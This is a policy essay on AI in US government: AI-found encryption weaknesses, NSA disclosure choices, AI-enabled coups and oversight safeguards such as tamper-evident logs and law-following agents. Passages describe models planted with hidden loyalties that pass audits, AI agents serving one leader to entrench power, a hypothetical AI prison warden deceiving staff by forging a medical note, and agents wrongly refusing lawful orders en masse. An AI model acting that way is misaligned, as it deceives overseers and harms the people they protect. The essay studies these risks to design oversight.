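*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports closer coordination between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers. Goldwasser accepts that researchers may need to hold back a dangerous discovery while others prepare defenses, but she opposes slowing the research itself. Cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried and failed to break it, and nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a few companies. The article discloses that Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

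Her argument is strong against a long pause. Federal agencies have until 2035 to finish moving to post-quantum encryption, with earlier deadlines for the most important systems, and foreign researchers are unlikely to stop making progress before then. Her argument is weaker against a short pause to improve security. According to VandeHei, intelligence officials feared that China might steal the companies' work, and a company that has not yet completed an attack has less to steal. Confining the work to a small team would also reduce the risk of theft, but would leave fewer independent researchers to check the results.

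### Why the NSA would want to fix a weakness and to keep it

The NSA protects the government's most sensitive networks and also intercepts foreign communications. Suppose a model finds a practical way to break an encryption system used by American hospitals, a US defense contractor and a foreign army. If the NSA reveals the weakness, the hospitals and the contractor can replace the system, but so can the foreign army. If it keeps the weakness secret, it can read the army's messages, but a rival that makes the same discovery can read the hospitals' files.

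A new method could also decrypt old messages. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later, and American agencies can do the same. A 2014 law generally sets a five-year limit on keeping messages that agencies intercept without a court order, but lets them keep encrypted ones longer. Some of those messages may belong to Americans.

A company and the NSA have kept such a discovery to themselves before. In the 1970s, IBM designed an encryption standard for the government and discovered a powerful general method of attack, now called differential cryptanalysis. IBM strengthened the standard against it but, after discussions with the NSA, kept the method secret. Other researchers published it around 1990. The secrecy may have preserved an NSA advantage against foreign ciphers. Outsiders spent years wondering whether the agency had hidden a weakness in the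 design.

### The process for disclosing software flaws

Since well before the current AI models, the government has had a procedure for a similar choice about software. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process decides whether to tell a manufacturer about a flaw that is not publicly known. A White House charter from November 2017 sets out the main steps:

1. An agency that finds a flaw sends it to the process's secretariat, which the NSA runs.
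2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day, and they have five business days to register an interest.
3. The agencies weigh how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much harm it could do, and how useful it is for intelligence or law enforcement.
4. If they cannot agree, a board with members from ten departments and agencies votes. An agency that loses can take the dispute to the National Security Council.
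5. If the government decides to disclose the flaw, it tries to do so within seven business days. If it keeps the flaw, the board reconsiders every year.

Keeping a software flaw secret can cause serious harm. The NSA used one in Microsoft Windows for years, until someone stole the tool that exploited it. The agency warned Microsoft, which issued a fix in March 2017. The tool appeared online in April, and in May attackers used it to spread WannaCry, malicious software that disrupted British hospitals whose computers lacked the fix.

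The charter could cover a weak encryption method, but its short deadlines suit flaws that a manufacturer can patch, and replacing an encryption method across the internet takes years. The charter also lets the government publish protective advice without revealing the flaw, which resembles what the NSA did on December 2. The public does not know whether officials put the companies' discoveries through this process. The charter allows agreements with private companies to restrict disclosure, so a confidentiality agreement with an AI developer might affect the outcome.

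Every member of the board belongs to the executive branch. A 2019 law entitles the congressional intelligence committees to yearly figures on how many flaws the process reviewed and how many the government disclosed. The public learns only the number disclosed, which was 39 for 2023. If the NSA used a new method to read encrypted messages, its duty to report significant intelligence activities should also apply. It is less clear whether that duty covers a request that a company pause its research, and the public does not know whether the agency told the committees about this request.

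### Keeping secrets from the public and from Congress

Secrecy is easiest to justify for technical details. Publishing the government's hacking tests could let a developer train a model to pass them, and publishing an attack on encryption would help criminals before hospitals and banks could respond. The NSA also has expertise that few other agencies can match. According to VandeHei, it issued its public warning sooner than even the companies expected, which is some evidence that it took its defensive duty seriously.

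Those reasons do not apply to everything the administration has withheld. It could publish the names of the companies in the testing framework, the number of models it has delayed, and an appeals procedure without helping an attacker. The same reasons are also weak grounds for excluding the intelligence committees, which routinely handle secrets.

Both the executive branch and the companies have these capabilities. A company could warn the public if officials left a dangerous weakness unfixed, but it depends on the government for contracts and cooperation on its next release.

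In the late 1970s, the Senate Intelligence Committee investigated a similar dispute over the NSA's part in IBM's encryption standard. The committee used classified material and published an unclassified summary in 1978. It found that the NSA had persuaded IBM that a shorter key was sufficient, but had not tampered with the design. The summary answered some of the public's questions without revealing the secret method of attack.

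## What failure would look like if an agency gained outsized capabilities

An agency with far better AI than its overseers could make serious mistakes or abuse its power with very few employees involved. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, published by the research organization Forethought, argues that in the extreme case a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power in an established democracy. The paper is mainly about future systems that outperform people at most government work, but milder forms of the same problem could weaken oversight much sooner.

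### Obedience, hidden loyalty and exclusive access

Anyone who tries to seize power today needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. In December 2024, South Korea's president declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament, which voted within hours to end martial law. Several commanders refused orders during the crisis, and Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* credits them with probably preventing a greater catastrophe.

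Davidson and colleagues warn that leaders could replace people who might refuse unlawful orders with AI systems that obey only those leaders. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) gives three reasons federal employees may resist such orders. The law protects employees who refuse to break it, a later administration may prosecute those who go along, and employees have their own moral and political commitments. An AI agent has none of these reasons to resist unless someone designs it to. It also will not call a journalist or an inspector general, because agencies will build their systems to keep secrets.

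Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that democracies have safeguards against turning their armed forces and intelligence services on their own people, but that leaders might get around them because AI tools need so few operators. He ranked the Chinese Communist Party as a greater danger and supported arming democracies with AI, within limits. Anthropic was then negotiating with the Department of Defense over such limits, so the essay also supported the company's side of an ongoing dispute.

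Davidson and colleagues also describe hidden loyalties, where the head of an AI project could train a model to pass every test but serve one person's interests once it was in use. An inspector general could obtain all the records of such a model and still not understand what it was doing. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) found that auditors who could only question a model seldom detected a planted loyalty, though they did better if they knew whom it favored. Checks of the training data caught it reliably. But agencies buy finished models, and the budget office's purchasing rules do not require vendors to hand over their training data. So unless the developer planted the loyalty, the developer is much better placed than the agency to find it.

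A few officials or company leaders could keep the most capable AI systems for themselves and use them for strategy, weapons design or hacking, while everyone else had weaker models. Agencies' early access to some new models is a mild version of this, but a 30-day lead matters little unless progress is very fast. Amodei worries about a lead that grows, because each generation of AI can help build the next. Overseers with weaker models might not understand a plan in time to object to it.

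### Reviewing a million files

An agency could lose its human witnesses even if its AI system were not superhuman. Suppose a benefits office wants to search one million files for grounds to stop payment. If a human examiner needs 20 minutes per file, the search would take about 333,000 hours, or about 167 staff-years at 2,000 hours a year.

AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. *Claude Fable 5.2* lists Anthropic's prices as $8 per million tokens the model reads and $40 per million it writes. If each file contains 5,000 tokens, or about 3,750 words, and the model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning and conclusions, each file costs four cents to read and four cents to write about. The million files would then cost $80,000. For the previous version of its models, Anthropic charged half price for large batches of non-urgent work,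 and a similar discount would cut the bill to $40,000.

The table assumes that a staff-year costs $100,000 and that five people spend a year running the AI project.

| | Human examiners | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | 167 staff-years | 5 staff-years |
| Cost | $16.7 million | $580,000, including $80,000 for the model |
| People who do the work | 167 over a year, or 2,000 to finish in a month | 5 |
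| Chance that at least one reports an improper order, if each has a 1 percent chance | 81 percent | 5 percent |

On these assumptions, there would be 162 fewer potential witnesses. The last row also assumes that each person decides independently, which is unrealistic because colleagues influence one another and a manager may pick loyal staff. The five people on the AI project would know more than an ordinary examiner, who sees only a small share of the files and may never learn why the office wants them reviewed. Even so, a manager can choose five people much more carefully than 167.

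The lower cost also weakens Congress's control of spending. To hire 167 examiners, the office would have to advertise the jobs and find $16.7 million, which would probably draw questions from budget officials. It might be able to pay $80,000 for the model under an existing software contract without asking anyone. If the files were ten times as long and the model wrote ten times as much, the bill would still be $800,000.

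### Errors that nobody notices

The least severe failure requires no bad intent. If the model misreads one type of form and wrongly recommends stopping payment in 1 percent of the million cases, 10,000 people could lose their benefits. Human examiners also make mistakes, but different examiners tend to make different ones, and a colleague may notice. Copies of one model with the same instructions are likely to repeat the same mistake.

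The first visible sign would probably be more appeals and more calls to members of Congress. The agency's appeals staff would notice the increase first, and the inspector general could then compare the files with the model's answers.

Much simpler software has already failed in this way. Michigan's unemployment agency let a computer system decide fraud cases without human review for nearly two years, until 2015, even though the people accused had good reason to complain. The agency later found that about 93 percent of some 22,000 automated fraud findings were wrong.

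Mistakes that hurt nobody immediately are harder to find. A veteran will not know to appeal if a model wrongly marks their scan as clear, and an analyst will not know about an intercepted warning that a model failed to translate. To find these errors, people would have to recheck a sample of the cases in which the model found nothing.

Automation makes errors easier to correct once someone finds them. The benefits office could fix its instructions and rerun all million files for another $80,000, while retraining 167 examiners and repeating their work would take another year.

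### Selective enforcement

A government could also use accurate results unfairly. Suppose a model searches a million tax returns and correctly finds small violations in 50,000, but officials pursue only the 200 filed by the President's critics. Each case might hold up in court on its own evidence. The abuse is in how officials chose the cases, which nobody could see by reading a single file.

The first visible sign would be an unusual number of opponents under investigation. Journalists and defense lawyers might notice it, but they could not see the similar people whom the agency left alone. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), the Supreme Court held that defendants who claim selective prosecution must produce some evidence that the government spared similar people before they can demand the government's files. An inspector general is better placed to detect the pattern because the office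 can compare both groups.

In 2013, after conservative groups complained that the Internal Revenue Service was delaying their applications for tax-exempt status, the Treasury's tax inspector general reported that staff had picked out applications with words such as "Tea Party" in their names. A second report in 2017 found that the agency had also used terms associated with left-leaning groups. The inspectors could reconstruct much of the selection because employees had written down the search terms and could answer questions about them. If the agency had used a language model, the equivalent of those search terms would be a prompt, which the agency might not keep.

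The law also relies on employees to report political pressure. It is a crime for the President, the Vice President, their staff and most Cabinet members to ask the Internal Revenue Service to audit a particular person, and an employee who receives such a request must report it to the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration. Because this duty applies to officers and employees, an AI agent that received the same request would not have to report it, although the person who sent it would still have committed a crime.

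### Entrenchment in power

In the most serious case, officials would use surveillance, propaganda or force to avoid losing power. Courts and Congress can order them to stop, but they rely on people to carry out those orders. The US Marshals, who enforce federal court orders, are part of the Justice Department, which is itself in the executive branch. If the armed forces and police depended mainly on AI systems that obeyed one leader, a court or Congress might have no practical way to enforce its orders.

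The first sign might be that overseers lose access. The Secretary of Defense might stop an inspector general's review, or several agencies might refuse GAO's requests at once. The defense and intelligence committees are well placed to see this pattern, because the law requires notice to Congress when an official uses the national security exceptions to stop a review. The warning would be ambiguous, because agencies also refuse access when no coup is under way. Several withheld records from GAO's audit of DOGE, for example, and gave ordinary legal reasons.

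Defiance of a court order is much clearer evidence, because the side that won the case would see it and return to the judge. But it could appear too late for the courts to prevent the harm. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that AI agents could finish a coordinated action before any court had time to stop it. The agents might also act online without revealing that they belonged to the government, leaving a victim unsure whom to sue.

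### Reasons to doubt the argument

Officials are legally liable for what they tell an AI system to do. An official who orders an illegal search commits the same offense whether an employee or an AI system carries it out. But in 2024 the Supreme Court gave Presidents broad immunity from prosecution for official acts, so subordinates' fear of prosecution matters more as a check on the President. A President with fewer human subordinates would have fewer people who might refuse an illegal order out of that fear.

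Liability is weakest when an AI agent chooses an illegal method on its own. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a state prison warden who punishes a prisoner by forging a doctor's note to withhold medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden, but might have nobody to sue if an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing. The relevant law covers only a "person", the state could be immune, and the agent would have deceived the staff who withheld the medicine.

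Rival agencies are another obstacle. The FBI, the military services and the intelligence agencies have separate leaders and compete for money and authority, and the states control their own police. A leader would have to win the support of many of them or keep them from reacting. This obstacle would weaken if they all relied on the same model, since a hidden loyalty in that model could affect them all. The Department of Defense's decision to buy from several companies is a useful safeguard, even though its stated purpose was to avoid dependence on one supplier.

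Leaks may also continue after agencies automate their work, because many people will still watch what AI systems do. The public learned of the false intelligence report about a Chinese ship because several people talked to CNN. But O'Keefe and colleagues list scandals that became public only because someone inside spoke up, including the torture of prisoners at Abu Ghraib. Officials might learn from such cases and give their most controversial work to AI systems.

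Congress sets the dates of national elections, and states and thousands of local offices run them, so it is hard for one federal agency to control the result. But voters cannot punish conduct they do not know about, and the two years between national elections may be a long time at the current pace of AI development.

Slow purchasing gives overseers some time to prepare. In April 2026, Brookings found that AI use was growing but remained concentrated in a few large agencies. That is only partly reassuring, because one large agency with weapons or intercepted messages could do serious harm.

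AI can also fail the people who try to rule with it. Any system that predicts who is a threat needs a threshold, and *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) argues that no setting is safe for the ruler. If the threshold is low, the government punishes loyal citizens and causes a backlash, but if it is high, the government misses real opponents. A model that wrongly flagged 1 percent of the people in a million files would give 10,000 people good reason to turn against the government. Such errors make lasting control less likely, but they would not protect the people wrongly flagged.

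Opponents and overseers can use AI too. The Digitalist Papers' *Misunderstanding AI's Democracy Problem* (2026) argues that AI helps everyone, including a political challenger with little money, pursue the goals they already had. The same low prices would let an inspector general have a different model reread the million benefit files for about $80,000, then investigate the cases where the two models disagreed. Forethought adds that AI systems write out their reasoning, which in principle makes them easier to audit than people.

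This objection is strong as long as overseers can get the files and comparable models. Better software would not have given auditors the records that agencies withheld in the DOGE audit. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a second essay by Amodei, proposes that anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government should have access to AI at least as capable as any the government may use against them. The same principle would help inspectors general, though the proposal does not mention them.

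The objections apply most strongly to a sudden seizure of power, which would have to overcome all of these obstacles at once. They apply less to undetected errors and selective enforcement, which an ordinary office could cause with existing models.

### Logs that reveal tampering

If AI leaves no human witnesses, agencies need to preserve other evidence. Forethought wants the law to require comprehensive logs of government AI use and to make those logs federal records. Developers usually cannot supply this evidence themselves, because government contracts often forbid them to keep any of the data.

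A log is more useful if nobody can change it secretly. A program can give each entry a short digital fingerprint, calculated from its text and the previous entry's fingerprint. If someone later edits a prompt, that entry's fingerprint and all later ones no longer match. The agency could still recalculate the whole chain after an edit, so it would need to send the latest fingerprint regularly to an inspector general or GAO. The fingerprint does not reveal the text, so the agency could share it without disclosing secrets.

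This would expose altered entries but not work the agency never logged. The logging therefore has to happen on the servers that run the model, where an employee cannot turn it off, and inspectors should compare the log with the computing bill.

Inspectors can also miss the problem even when the log is complete. If a fault affects 1 percent of the million benefit files, an inspector who checks 300 at random has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one example. At 20 minutes each, that takes 100 hours. But if officials single out 200 opponents among a million people, a random sample of 300 has only a 6 percent chance of including any of them. To find selective enforcement, inspectors would do better to read the instructions that officials gave the model and compare everyone it flagged with everyone the agency pursued.

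Forethought also suggests that software could flag suspicious behavior and alert a special court or a congressional committee. Too many false alarms would make overseers ignore the system, and someone would have to decide what counts as suspicious. It would be easier to start with a narrow rule, such as an alert whenever anyone turns off logging.

### Shared control and outside experts

Many organizations require two people to approve a dangerous action. The military uses a two-person rule for handling nuclear weapons, although the President alone can order their use. A similar rule could require two offices to approve any use of the strongest AI systems for especially sensitive work, such as large-scale surveillance inside the United States. People would again be able to witness the work and refuse to approve it, but two officials are a weak check on a President who can dismiss them both.

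Bodies outside the executive branch could also have some control over autonomous weapons. Amodei fears that only a few people could have their "fingers on the button" of a drone army. He has suggested that a legal panel or the courts might control an off switch for fully autonomous weapons, and that the law should ban their use inside the country. NSPM-11 bars companies from holding an off switch over systems that personnel depend on, but it does not obviously forbid giving one to a court.

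Giving a court an off switch would be risky in wartime, because judges cannot follow a battle and an enemy might try to trigger the switch. A President would also probably challenge the switch as interference with the command of the armed forces. The case for it is much stronger at home, where the government can usually wait for a judge, as it does when it seeks a search warrant.

Forethought proposes a different limit, on how much autonomous force any one person can command. Soldiers could then use their weapons without waiting for a court, but a large operation would need more people to cooperate. The limit would have to cover connected systems as a group, or one commander could get around it by directing many small units through a single AI agent.

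Overseers also need people who can understand the information they obtain. Congress could fund specialists with security clearances for GAO and the intelligence committees, and let the Gang of Eight bring one to briefings on covert action. This would cost little compared with what agencies spend on AI. But the executive branch investigates and approves most clearances, so an agency under scrutiny might have some influence over who can examine it.

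Some AI companies now let outside assessors work inside the company, and agencies could do the same. A resident assessor could watch how a system worked from day to day, while an inspector general often arrives after a complaint. The assessor would need a fixed term, access to the logs and a legal right to report to Congress. Without these, an agency could end the arrangement after a critical report. More people would also see classified work, so agencies would have a fair argument for allowing only a few assessors.

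All these measures take time and money. Forethought accepts that its proposals could slow adoption, which it considers a serious drawback because a democracy also has to survive competition from abroad. It favors safeguards that have little effect on what the systems can do. Logs meet that standard better than a rule requiring two offices to approve each use.

### Models that refuse unlawful orders

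The government could require its AI agents to refuse illegal orders, in addition to using outside checks. *Law-Following AI*, by O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes agents that are loyal to the people they work for, but only within the law. The paper uses the term "AI henchmen" for agents that obey the law only when breaking it might get their bosses into trouble.

Under earlier proposals, programmers would have translated each law into computer code. Current models can read statutes and court decisions directly, so a developer could train an agent to apply the law as written and consult a lawyer in hard cases. This newer proposal would cover a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law, and would put legal duties on the agents themselves. Agents that could not reliably follow the law would be ineligible for certain government jobs.

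The idea of law-following AI is still developing. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) calls it a "plausibly desirable" technology, and *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines its technical limits and legal basis. An AI agent might refuse illegal orders in every test and still obey one later, for much the same reason that auditors can miss a hidden loyalty.

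The main political objection is that neither a model nor the company that made it should overrule the chain of command, which resembles the government's case against Anthropic. The law is also often unclear. Judges disagree about whether the government needs a warrant to search intercepted messages for an American's name, so an agent told to follow the law would have to choose an interpretation. If it chose wrongly, it might refuse a lawful search during an emergency. An enemy might also learn to trick it into refusing.

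Supporters can reply that the chain of command has never required people to obey every order. Service members must obey lawful orders, and a court can punish them for carrying out clearly illegal ones. An agent that refuses an order also does not take command, because the officer can still assign the task to a person, who must then decide whether to do it. And if Congress decided which laws an agent must follow, elected lawmakers would set the limits instead of a company.

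The comparison with a soldier has limits. A soldier who wrongly refuses an order can face a court-martial, and the refusal usually affects one post, whereas a faulty model could make thousands of agents refuse at once. Under NSPM-11, officials could also see a refusal that a company built into its model as a forbidden power to disable the system. An agency could avoid this second problem by writing the refusal requirement itself and testing it before use.

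This favors a narrow rule under which AI agents could refuse only clearly illegal orders, such as an order to forge a medical record, and would send doubtful ones to a government lawyer. If an agent refused, a named officer could override it by signing a written order, which would go automatically to the inspector general. The officer would remain in command, but a person would again know about the order and could be held responsible for it. The rule would not stop a leader who had one loyal officer willing to sign.
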